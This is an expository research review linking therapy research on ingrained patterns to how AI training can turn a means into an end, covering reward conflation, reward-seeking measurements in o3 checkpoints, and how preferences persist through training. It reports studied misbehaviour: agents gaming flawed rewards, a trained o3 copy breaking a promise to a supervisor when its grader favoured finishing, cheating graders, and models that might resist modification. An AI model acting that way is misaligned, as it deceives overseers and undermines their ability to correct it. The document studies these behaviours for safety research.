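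Proponents of other therapies explain their results in the same way. *Theoretical and clinical insights into the psychological mechanisms and active ingredients* is about emotional freedom techniques, in which patients tap on points on the body while thinking about something distressing. Advocates of the techniques also attribute lasting improvement to reconsolidation and "permanent erasure". They may be right that very different procedures can produce the same change in the brain. But then a patient's improvement can't show that this change took place, because any therapy that helped would count as support.

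To judge whether a change is permanent, Ecker and his co-authors look for three signs: the old triggers no longer produce the feeling, the symptom stops, and both changes last without effort. These are sensible checks, but a well-suppressed fear can also pass them for a while, just as Bouton's rats seemed calm until they changed boxes. Long follow-ups are therefore essential, preferably with a deliberate attempt to bring the pattern back. If it never returned, the patient might not care whether the memory was erased or just inaccessible.

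### Depression, personality and schema therapy

Studies of ordinary therapy provide more evidence about how long changes last. Forster and colleagues note that depression often recurs after successful treatment, and that each episode makes another more likely. Yet therapy does have some lasting effect. In a 2005 trial by Steven Hollon and colleagues, about 31% of people who had responded to cognitive therapy relapsed in the year after it ended, compared with about 76% of people who had responded to antidepressants and then switched to a placebo.

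Some of these relapses may have had new causes, such as a divorce. To tell a new illness from the return of an old pattern, researchers would need to know whether the same beliefs came back, and whether they came back in people whose lives had stayed much the same.

Therapy can also change traits that people usually think of as fixed. Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 207 studies in *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention* (2017). Over an average of 24 weeks, people's traits shifted by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 64th percentile. Emotional stability changed most. The changes persisted at later follow-ups, so they were probably not just a good mood at the end of treatment. The type of therapy made little difference, which suggests no single technique is essential for this much change.

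Schema therapy aims at deeper patterns more directly. The psychologist Jeffrey Young developed it for people with lasting expectations, which he called schemas, such as that everyone will abandon them. Over a year or more, patients revisit painful memories in imagination, test their expectations in the relationship with the therapist and practise acting differently. In a 2006 Dutch trial by Josephine Giesen-Bloo and colleagues, 86 people with borderline personality disorder had up to three years of either schema therapy or transference-focused therapy, a psychoanalytic treatment. About 45% of those in schema therapy recovered, compared with 24% of the others.

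In 2014, Lotte Bamelis and colleagues reported a larger trial of 323 people with other personality disorders, most often avoidant, dependent or obsessive-compulsive. Three years after treatment began, about 80% of those given schema therapy no longer met the criteria for their disorder, compared with about half of those given the usual treatment. This is good evidence that long-standing patterns can change. But someone can stop meeting the criteria because she has learned to notice her fear of abandonment and not act on it. Neither trial was designed to test whether the fear itself had gone.

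### Patterns that feel like part of the self

Richard didn't want his self-doubt, but some patients value the pattern that harms them. Clinicians call such patterns *egosyntonic*, meaning they fit the person's self-image. The best-known example is anorexia nervosa, in which people starve themselves and fear gaining weight. Lucy Serpell and colleagues (1999) asked 18 patients to write two letters to their anorexia, one addressing it as a friend and the other as an enemy. In the friendly letters, patients often thanked it for protecting them and giving them control.

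In 2003 Jacinta Tan, Tony Hope and Anne Stewart published interviews with ten young women with anorexia. Some described it as part of their identity and felt that they would lose part of themselves if it vanished. For a woman who feels this way, recovery involves a loss that Richard never faced.

Such a pattern also gives a therapist fewer beliefs to disprove, and coherence therapy needs an experience that contradicts a belief. If a patient believes that eating a slice of bread will make her enormous, she can eat it and find out. If she believes that refusing food makes her feel strong, she may be right. And if she has come to value thinness for itself, as the miser values money, she isn't predicting anything that an experience could disprove.

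Treatment results fit this account. In a 2005 trial by Katherine Halmi and colleagues, 122 people with anorexia were assigned to talking therapy, an antidepressant or both, and nearly half dropped out. People with bulimia binge and then try to undo it. They usually hate their binges, and talking therapy tends to work better for them than for adults with anorexia.

Besides identity, the two disorders also differ because anorexia involves starvation, which changes how people think. In the 1940s Ancel Keys and colleagues put 36 healthy men in Minnesota on a semi-starvation diet for about six months, and many became withdrawn and preoccupied with food. Those men wanted to eat and generally recovered when they could, so starvation doesn't fully explain anorexia. But it may make a patient's ideas harder to change, which is one reason doctors try to restore her weight early in treatment.

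The psychiatrist Timothy Walsh has proposed that dieting begins as a means to some reward, such as praise or a sense of control, and becomes automatic with repetition. In 2018 Joanna Steinglass, Walsh and colleagues compared a therapy aimed at eating routines with supportive talking therapy in 22 hospital patients. Patients' routines were less automatic after the first therapy than after the second. A patient could lose such a routine and still want to be thin.

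The friendly letters suggest another approach. If a patient values anorexia for the control it gives her, a therapist can help her find control elsewhere, perhaps through work or by leaving a household where others decide everything. If she then cares less about being thin, thinness was at least partly a means to control. If she welcomes having more control but keeps starving herself, she may want thinness for its own sake, or she may be continuing her routines out of habit.

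## How training can turn a means into an end in an AI model

A patient who now wants to be thin for its own sake may not know when dieting stopped being a means to something else. The developers of an AI model have better records, because they know what they rewarded and can save copies of the model during training. Training can turn a means into an end in two ways. The developers may mistakenly reward a means as though it were their ultimate goal. Or the model may come to pursue a behaviour that earned reward, or even reward itself, for its own sake.

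### Rewarding a step towards the goal

Marklund and colleagues, who described Alice and her vegetables, studied the first way. They distinguish the *reward* of a situation from its *value*. The reward is how good it is for a person to be in that situation now. The value is the total reward, above her long-run average, that she would collect from then on if she acted as well as possible. Standing in a queue for a concert has a low reward but a high value, because the concert comes afterwards.

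A reward function *conflates* the two if it is a blend of them. Write r for the true reward, V for the value and r̂ for the *proxy*, the reward function that developers actually train the AI on. Then the proxy conflates reward and value if

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

where β, the degree of conflation, is more than 0 and at most 1. The numbers c (which must be positive) and k only change the scale and the zero point, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and don't affect which behaviour is best.

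Their main example has three states. In the *common* and *instrumental* states, the agent chooses at each step to move or stay. It gets no reward in the common state, and each attempt to leave succeeds only with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the instrumental state, where it gets a reward of −1 per step. From there it can move to the *terminal* state, which gives a large reward M, but it must then immediately return to the common state.

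Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step in each of the other two states. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 a step, the best possible result. The worst possible result is −1 a step, from staying in the instrumental state forever.

Suppose the developers' proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental state +1 instead of −1. Under this proxy, an agent that always moves earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 a step, while one that stays in the instrumental state earns 1 a step. The agent that maximizes proxy reward therefore stays there, and its true average reward falls to −1 a step. A proxy reward of only 0.2 for the instrumental state, a hundredth of the reward for the terminal state, would also keep it there.

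Conflation easily produces an error of this size, because the instrumental state has the lowest reward of the three but almost the highest value:

| State | True reward | Value, counting the common state as 0 | Proxy made of 90% reward and 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | 18.63 | 0.96 |
| Terminal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.98 |

With these numbers, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.06. The threshold is roughly 1/M + ε, so a larger prize and a longer wait make the agent more sensitive to a small error. The paper's main theorem is that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the behaviour that scores best on the proxy earns an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

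This result depends on the long wait. If the agent could leave the common state at the first attempt, it would reach the terminal state every third step. With the mistaken +1, always moving would then earn 7 a step by the proxy, far more than staying, so the mistake would do no harm. With M at 20, the agent would still go to the terminal state even if the proxy consisted entirely of value.

### How the mistake arises

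Developers sometimes reward intermediate steps deliberately, because an agent learns faster if it doesn't have to wait for the final result. But they can also confuse a means with an end when they fit a reward function to people's choices. Suppose a person compares two short clips of an agent's behavior that start from the same situation. She may choose the one that ends in a more promising position, although nothing good has happened in it yet. The usual method assumes that she considered only the rewards within the clips, so it treats reaching that position as rewarding in itself.

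Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the reward function learned from unlimited data equals the value plus a constant. In the example above, the proxy reward would then be about 18.6 a step for staying in the instrumental state and about 0.4 for always moving. If people compare longer clips, the learned function is a blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions probably won't fit the exact definition of conflation. The theorem is therefore a warning about a kind of mistake, but it can't predict how often developers make it.

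In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function fitted to human feedback. The agent needed to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there because the learned function rewarded it for being there.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at first, then for gradually longer. A reward function fitted to choices between therapists' transcripts might reward each short success. The AI could then get the most reward by asking for one minute of restraint again and again, because a cured patient leaves and provides no further reward.

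In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues published one remedy, which is to reward progress and subtract the same amount for going back. An agent then gains nothing from these rewards and penalties by going in a circle or staying still. In the three-state example, an agent that stayed in the instrumental state would again receive a reward of −1 per step. But developers must know which part of the reward is for progress, and a reward function learned from people's choices doesn't separate that part out.

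For an ideal agent that maximized the mistaken proxy, the instrumental state would be an end. In the devaluation test, the terminal state stops being worth anything. A person would then have no reason to enter the instrumental state, but the agent would still go there for the +1. The agent would also pass the substitute-route test, because if it could no longer stay in the instrumental state, it would go round the whole loop to visit it again.

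A trained agent may be simpler than that. The one on the ladder could have learned a habit of climbing and stopping. If researchers removed the ladder and the agent looked for another way up to the same spot, being there would look more like an end.

### Training a model to prefer a word

The second way can occur even when developers reward exactly what they want. The rewarded behaviour might come to matter to the model in some way that the reward function doesn't specify. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looked for signs of this inside Qwen3-8B, a small open language model.

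A language model computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each word or piece of a word it processes. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space and look for directions that correspond to something meaningful. Jiang and colleagues wanted to find a direction that showed whether the model was on course to succeed.

They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt scores +1 or −1. For the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations before the dash from its average activations after it. They averaged these differences across all the conversations to get a direction they call the *value axis*. The axis could also separate text before and after success for 25 rules that they hadn't used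 to build it.

The axis was related to confidence in other tasks. On competition mathematics problems, activations tended to be higher on the axis when the model wrote that its answer was correct, and they dropped just before it wrote something like "wait" and backtracked. The model backtracked less often when the researchers pushed the activations up the axis and more often when they pushed them down.

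The researchers then trained 50 copies of the model, each to prefer a different target word, such as "accordion", when choosing from a short list. They used direct preference optimization, which shows a model pairs of answers and makes one more likely relative to the other. After training, the models chose their target word 88% of the time, up from 27%. To measure the effect on the axis, the researchers put each word on the list into the model's answer in turn. The target word scored highest in 21% of trials before training, about what chance would produce, and in 36.2% afterward.

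Nothing in the training referred to the axis, so this rise is a side effect. But it is much smaller than the change in behaviour. The models picked their word almost nine times in ten, yet some other word scored higher on the axis in nearly two-thirds of the trials. If the axis measured how much a model wanted a word, the models would often have chosen words they wanted less.

Jiang and colleagues offer the better interpretation that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than the desirability of the word. In ten of the trained models, they compared the preferred word's score in the model's answer with its score in the user's list. In the answer, the share of trials in which it scored highest rose from 24.1% to 35.9%. In the user's list, where the model had not yet committed to anything, the share rose only from 19.3% to 20.2%. Pushing a word up the axis in the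 user's list also did not make the original model choose it more often.

A second axis, built by comparing whole paragraphs before and after the first approval, behaved differently. Pushing a word up this axis increased the original model's choice of it from 37.7% to 44.1%. This axis may come closer to measuring how good something seems, but the effect is modest.

The extra confidence also affected other work. When the researchers asked 20 of the models to name things in a program after their preferred word, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer explanatory comments. Other words didn't have this effect, and models trained to avoid a word wrote more when they had to use it.

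None of this shows that "accordion" had become an end. To apply the devaluation test, researchers could tell a model that choosing the word would now spoil the user's work, and see whether the model still chose it. For the substitute-route test, they could leave "accordion" off the list but let the model request a new list. The model would probably pick another word, which would suggest that choosing "accordion" was a reinforced response. That explanation would be less plausible if the model kept requesting lists until "accordion" appeared.

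### Turner's argument that reward is not the aim

If a behaviour can become an end for a model, perhaps reward can too. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" against the common assumption that an AI trained with rewards will want reward, much as a dog trained with biscuits wants biscuits.

Turner points out that the training algorithm uses reward only to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. It doesn't give the model the reward as a trainer gives a dog a biscuit. Suppose a trainer rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations as it does this are about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. Even if the robot later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to want anyone to press it. Turner concludes that such systems would not come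 to value reward above all else.

A 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues fits this view. They trained an agent on a video game, rewarding it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, so it was not pursuing the coin or the reward. It could still get past obstacles in unfamiliar levels, so reaching the end looks more like a goal it had acquired than a fixed sequence of movements.

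However, the argument depends on what a system is computing when it earns its reward. Turner's robot starts with no information about the button, but a language model has learned from its training text how developers train and test AI. If the model sometimes works out how a grader will score its answer, and this gets it a better score, training will strengthen that reasoning just as it strengthens the robot's handling of rubbish. Reward could therefore become an aim even if Turner's account of how reward works is correct, so his prediction that this won't happen needs evidence from actual models.

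### Changing what a model has learned about its grader

Such evidence is hard to get, because when the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intent. Telling a model that the two conflict doesn't work well. In one experiment, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

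Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, got round this problem by fine-tuning two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. The first copy's documents said that the automated grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If the first copy used its grader's preferred style in 70% of its programs and the second copy used that same style in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 40 percentage points. The researchers call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour follows what it has learned about the grader's preferences.

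The method had to set two parties against each other. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes earlier attempts that used documents about only one party. A test model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a certain style, reasoned that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style. With two opposing parties, the method correctly identified whom each of three test models had learned to please on short programming tasks. It also gave a gap of 86 points for a model trained to cheat its graders, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

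The researchers then applied the method to copies saved during a training run of OpenAI's model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Over 14 sets of programming tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training continued. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leaders or European law against each other.

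They also tested honesty, which matters more than programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 trials of each kind.

| Saved copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
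|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy had broken its promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so the documents on the left hardly changed its behaviour, while those on the right made it much more honest. Both sets made the early copy more honest, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. But the difference between the two columns measures the grader's influence, and it was nearly five times as large in the late copy as in the early one.

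The late copy of o3 applied something it had learned in one setting to its behaviour in another, just as the rats did when they stopped pressing a lever for food they had come to dislike. The documents never showed an AI model acting on the grader's wishes. A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises wouldn't change like this.

In this task, honesty was largely a means for the late copy. It kept its promise when it had learned that the grader would reward honesty, and mostly broke it when it had learned the opposite. Approval also does well on the substitute-route test, because the copy switched to whichever behaviour would earn it.

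### Whether approval is an end or another means

A model could seek a grader's approval for its own sake or to protect something else, for example by keeping developers from changing it. Højmark and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish these cases, since both kinds of model would follow the grader.

The devaluation test could help. Researchers could train a copy of the model on documents saying that grades no longer affect training or any other decision. A model that wanted approval only to avoid being changed should then lose interest in it. If the model still followed the grader, approval might be an end, or following graders might be a very general habit. To tell which, researchers could block the usual ways of pleasing the grader and see whether the model looked for a new one.

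The o3 results also have limits. They concern copies without safety training, mostly doing programming tasks, and the researchers can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published copies from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. One small project on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 results, but it suggests that this kind of training needn't always produce reward-seeking.

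Findings from Anthropic's models give the idea some further support. Højmark and colleagues report that researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5. Pushing the model's activations away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. The representation therefore helped the model earn reward, but this doesn't show that the model wanted approval for its own sake.

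### Why some traits spread during training

If training strengthens whatever leads to reward, researchers want to know in advance whether that will include reasoning about graders. For this purpose, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more or less common. The hope is that measurements can replace some of the verbal arguments about what training will favour.

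*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. According to the equation's simplest form, a trait spreads in proportion to how closely it goes together with success. In one simulation, reward depended only on the quality of an action, yet a separate trait spread when it tended to accompany high quality and declined when it tended to accompany low quality. A trait that no action displayed could not spread.

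A trait that spreads this way was never a means to anything. If a model's best answers happened to be slightly more apologetic than the others, training could make it apologize more, even though apologizing had never earned it any reward. Looking for a purpose behind the apologies would be a mistake, as it would be with a fear of dogs that came from being bitten.

How common a behaviour is at the start also matters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation that predicted whether various kinds of misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions, based on each behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. A similar equation for the reward itself, with one constant fitted to a single training run, predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of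 0.79 between predicted and actual rises.

In a simple equation of this kind, the logarithm of a behaviour's odds rises at a steady rate as long as its advantage stays constant. A behaviour that starts in one answer in 10,000 would take about twice as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts in one in 100. So reasoning about graders could be very rare at first and still become common, if it reliably earned more reward and training went on long enough.

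More varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely, according to *Physics of RL*, which uses a simplified mathematical model. Training strengthens a trick for one kind of puzzle only when that puzzle comes up, but working out what the grader rewards can help with every task. In the mathematical model, enough variety could make reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start. This explains how Turner could be right about a robot that only handles rubbish and wrong about a language model trained on thousands of different tasks, though the result is not a measurement of real systems.

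Such a model might instead pursue something closely related to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible as a desire for high reward on the current task. One possible example is a model that wants to avoid being modified, which might behave during training just like a model that wants reward.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

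Turner's view and the reward-seeking view predict different behavior from a model that has learned to do a job well and then finds out that nobody will grade its work. If Turner is right and training has mainly strengthened computations about the job, the model should continue much as before. If the model has instead learned to pursue the grader's approval, the quality of its work should depend on whether it expects a grader.

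Another test would be to give the model a way to raise its score without doing the job, such as editing the file that records the score. This would have to be a kind of cheating the model had never seen in training. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without considering its reward. If the model found and used an unfamiliar way to raise its score, and ignored it when the score no longer counted, its behavior would be much harder to explain as habit.

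Researchers could also test the prediction about variety by training copies of the same model for the same length of time, some on a few kinds of task and others on many. If the copies with more varied training followed the grader more, that would support the mathematical model. The results may still differ between settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on what generally pleases users in ordinary conversation but think explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its reinforcement learning. Turner's view could then be right for conversation but not for when the model writes code.

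## Why learned preferences can outlast a change of training

Developers usually train a model for more than one thing. They might reward it for solving programming tasks, then for being honest, and each round of training may neither reward nor penalise what the last one taught. A preference from an earlier round can still survive, partly because reinforcement learning adjusts a behaviour in proportion to how often the model already shows it.

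### One step of training

Suppose a model can answer a request in three ways, A, B and C. Each has a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the *softmax*: it raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. The standard *policy-gradient* rule then updates every score:

change in score = step size × probability × (reward − average reward)

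The part in brackets is the option's *advantage*, or how much better it does than the model's average answer. Suppose A and B each earn a reward of 1 and C earns nothing. If the model chooses A 30% of the time and B 10% of the time, its average reward is 0.4. With a step size of 1, the first step looks like this:

| Option | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
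| A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.18 | 0.383 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.06 | 0.113 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0.504 |

A and B are equally good, but the model chooses A three times as often, so A's score rises three times as much. A was 3 times as likely as B before the training step and is about 3.38 times as likely after it.

This lead keeps growing as long as C still has some probability. If the training steps are very small, A is about 24 times as likely as B by the time C's probability has fallen to 1%. Training has turned a mild preference for A into a strong one, even though the developers never rewarded A more than B.

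Once C is gone, the average reward is 1, the advantages of A and B are both zero, and the scores stop changing. Training therefore does not change a preference that doesn't reduce reward. If A means fixing a bug and adding a joke, and B means fixing it without a joke, rewarding working code will never remove the jokes.

If the developers start rewarding only B when the model already chooses A 98% of the time, B's score rises by 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, in the first step. It would have risen by 0.25 if the model had been choosing A and B equally often. The old preference slows the learning of the new one, but the new one replaces it if training continues long enough.

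A behaviour that almost never occurs in training receives almost no correction. If a model would insult the user in one answer in a million, even a penalty ten times as large as the usual reward would lower the score for insults by only about a hundred-thousandth per step. In practice, developers train on a sample of the model's answers, which would probably contain no insults. The same problem arises when a behaviour appears only in response to a rare trigger.

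### What the toy model leaves out

This example follows a toy model published in 2026 by researchers at Geodesic, who study how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns. They proved that, with infinitely small training steps, the more common of two equally good options always increases its lead as long as a worse option remains. They also simulated training on random samples of answers, with the two good options starting out equally common. Whichever came up more often in the first few samples tended to win, so identical starting points could lead to different preferences.

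An early lead doesn't protect a preference forever if another option earns more. In one of Geodesic's simulations, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating succeeds on all of them. If cheating is rare at first, the model learns to work honestly. But even when the model cheats only 1% of the time, cheating earns about 0.2 more than average, so the score for cheating rises by 0.002 a step, and with enough training the model switches to cheating.

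The researchers also applied the model to motives. If an AI sometimes writes good code to be helpful and sometimes to get a high score, rewarding good code strengthens both motives, and whichever was more common at the start comes to dominate.

Geodesic's researchers say that none of this proves that language models behave the same way. Their model has one task and very few options, each with a separate score. In a real network, the same weights produce many behaviours, so rewarding one behaviour can change others, including some that never came up in training.

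### Checks on language models

Some of these predictions hold in language models. The company Reflection wanted its Beam model to admit when it didn't know an answer. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the model almost never did this at first, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to strengthen. The developers first trained it to imitate a set of responses, about two-thirds of which were refusals to answer, and then rewarded it for declining when it would otherwise have been wrong.

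*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes small language models that learned a puzzle game by imitating an ideal player, who sometimes switches to another option after a failure. When the researchers made switching rare in the games the models imitated, reinforcement learning made it even rarer.

In the Beam developers' equation, a behaviour's growth also depends on how common the behaviour is. Rarity is therefore a much greater handicap than it would be if the logarithm of the odds rose at a steady rate. With the same advantage, a behaviour that starts in one answer in 10,000 would take more than ninety times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts in one in 100. If the logarithm of the odds rose steadily, it would take twice as long.

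According to the same equation, a behaviour that earns the same reward as the alternatives stays as common as it was before reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a similar result for five internal features of a small model learning to solve arithmetic problems. These features had no relation to reward at the start, and over 20 training steps they stayed close to their original levels overall, although some varied along the way.

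The same researchers found that chance can greatly affect which strategy a model learns. They gave another small model multiple-choice sums, each with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. When the suggestions were right 75% or 90% of the time, two out of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. The remaining run, which differed only in its random details, did not. A model trained without suggestions got 99% of the sums right, so following the suggestions earned less reward than doing the arithmetic would have.

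But a behaviour can also spread because it suits the problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) studied small models that already knew more than one way to reason. Reinforcement learning taught them to use the best method for each problem, so they most often used the methods that suited the most common problems. To tell whether a method spread for this reason or because the model already favoured it, researchers could keep the problems the same and vary how often the model uses each method before training.

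### Agents that learn one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to an old goal when the reward changes. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a maze. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it. Each attempt took place in a new maze.

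The researchers trained twelve agents to find one object each, then trained 96 copies of these agents on a second object, for 108 agents in total. To find out what the agents preferred, the researchers put each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on.

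Most agents had consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, although nothing in the training required this. Using three-quarters of the pairs, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess player's rating. These scores predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

The agents also kept their old preferences. One agent learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross. Afterwards it valued crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross lacked these preferences. Across all the agents with two goals, a colour or shape that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in agents with otherwise matching training whose goals had never included it.

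Old preferences could also hinder new ones. An agent that learned to find a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This is probably because the first agent already approached red objects, so it was soon earning the reward and had little left to learn about crosses. Similarly, in Rescorla and Wagner's equation for a rat's expectation of a shock, the rat learns less the closer its expectation already is to what happens.

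### Predicting what an agent will prefer

Partly inspired by Rescorla's work, Brown and Young built a method called *latent policy gradients* to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. The method simulates training on only ten numbers, one for the value of each colour and shape, instead of the 4.8 million adjustable numbers in the agent's network. An object's value is roughly the sum of the values of its colour and its shape.

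In the simulation, training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal is worth pursuing, then stops. Suppose that a goal must reach a value of 2, all features start at 0, and the agent learns about colour and shape equally fast. This simplified version gives the following values:

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
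| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because learning to find a red cross doesn't lower them. In the third, red already has a value of 1, so the red cross needs only one more point, which is split equally between red and cross. Reversing the order changes the result only when the two goals have something in common, and the real agents followed the same pattern.

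The full method also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature affecting the value of another. The researchers fitted 57 numbers to the choices of 298 agents, including 190 that had trained under additional conditions, many of them with unrewarded objects in the maze. The method's error was 0.15, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.37 for random guessing and 0.20 for a version that considered only the latest goal. Even when fitted only to agents with one goal, it predicted the preferences of agents with two goals better than the alternatives did. A version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well overall, so order matters less than the few striking cases suggest.

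An agent that still heads for blue diamonds has to find a new route in every maze, so it isn't just repeating a sequence of movements. But its second round of training included no blue diamonds, so it couldn't learn that they no longer earned a reward. Its preference may therefore be an outdated plan, like the mistaken saver's thrift. Researchers could train it further in mazes that contain both a blue diamond and a red cross, but reward it only for reaching the cross. Brown and Young's equations predict that this would lower the values of blue and diamond.

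The experiment used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of task, and trained each agent only once. Language models also go through several types of training, not all of which follow the policy-gradient rule.

### Language models after further training

Supervised fine-tuning can change a rare behaviour much faster than reinforcement learning can, because developers supply examples of the behaviour and the model doesn't have to produce it by itself. When developers train a model on an example of answer B, B's score rises by the step size times one minus B's probability. If the model gives answer B only 2% of the time, the score rises by 0.98 times the step size, about fifty times as much as in the equivalent step of reinforcement learning.

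*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked the values of a seven-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 through its training. The researchers used 43,960 requests that each made the model favour one of two values, such as playfulness or sensitivity about mental health. They used its answers to rank 265 values at each stage. The ranking changed most when the model learned to follow instructions by imitating examples, and during the direct preference optimization on pairs of answers that followed. It changed least during reinforcement learning.

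The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had little effect because it rewarded only answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Playfulness would neither help nor harm such answers, so rewarding them would not change how playful the model was. But the stages also differed in other ways, and many of the 265 values rose and fell together because they depended on how often the model refused requests.

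Olmo 3 also shows how easily one stage of training can undo another. The model became more cautious about harmful requests when it learned from examples, then lost much of that caution during preference optimization, although the developers had selected the data carefully. Beam's developers found that reinforcement learning could also make an existing behaviour much more or much less common.

A more pessimistic view is that training for good behaviour never changes a model very deeply. Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. In one experiment, they found it easier to train a later copy of a model back towards an earlier stage than to train an earlier copy forward, for every model and dataset they tried. The theory, as *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026)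 explains it, is that pretraining has a much stronger influence because it uses far more text than the later training.

Ji and colleagues also found that models trained on more examples of good behaviour performed better at first, but deteriorated faster when they were then trained on bad examples. If these models were quickly returning to what they had learned in pretraining, the good training had suppressed that earlier learning rather than removed it. However, the bad examples also taught the bad behaviour directly, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was a return.

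OpenAI researchers got a more encouraging result with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and caution in realistic conversations, which made up 5% of its reinforcement learning. They then fine-tuned both this model and a copy from before reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

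| Test | Copy from before reinforcement learning | Model rewarded for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment Questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec Compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The model with the good traits still became considerably worse on the two health tests, though less so than the other copy. But it kept much more of its good behaviour on the three tests unrelated to health. Similarly, the maze agents kept their preferences for things that the second round of training did not involve.

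The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so a large amount of any kind might have had the same effect. They made a fairer comparison in another test, but it measured whether models resisted an instruction to behave like a bad doctor, not whether they resisted further training. In that test, a model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning lost 0.25 points on average, while the one with the good traits lost 0.12.

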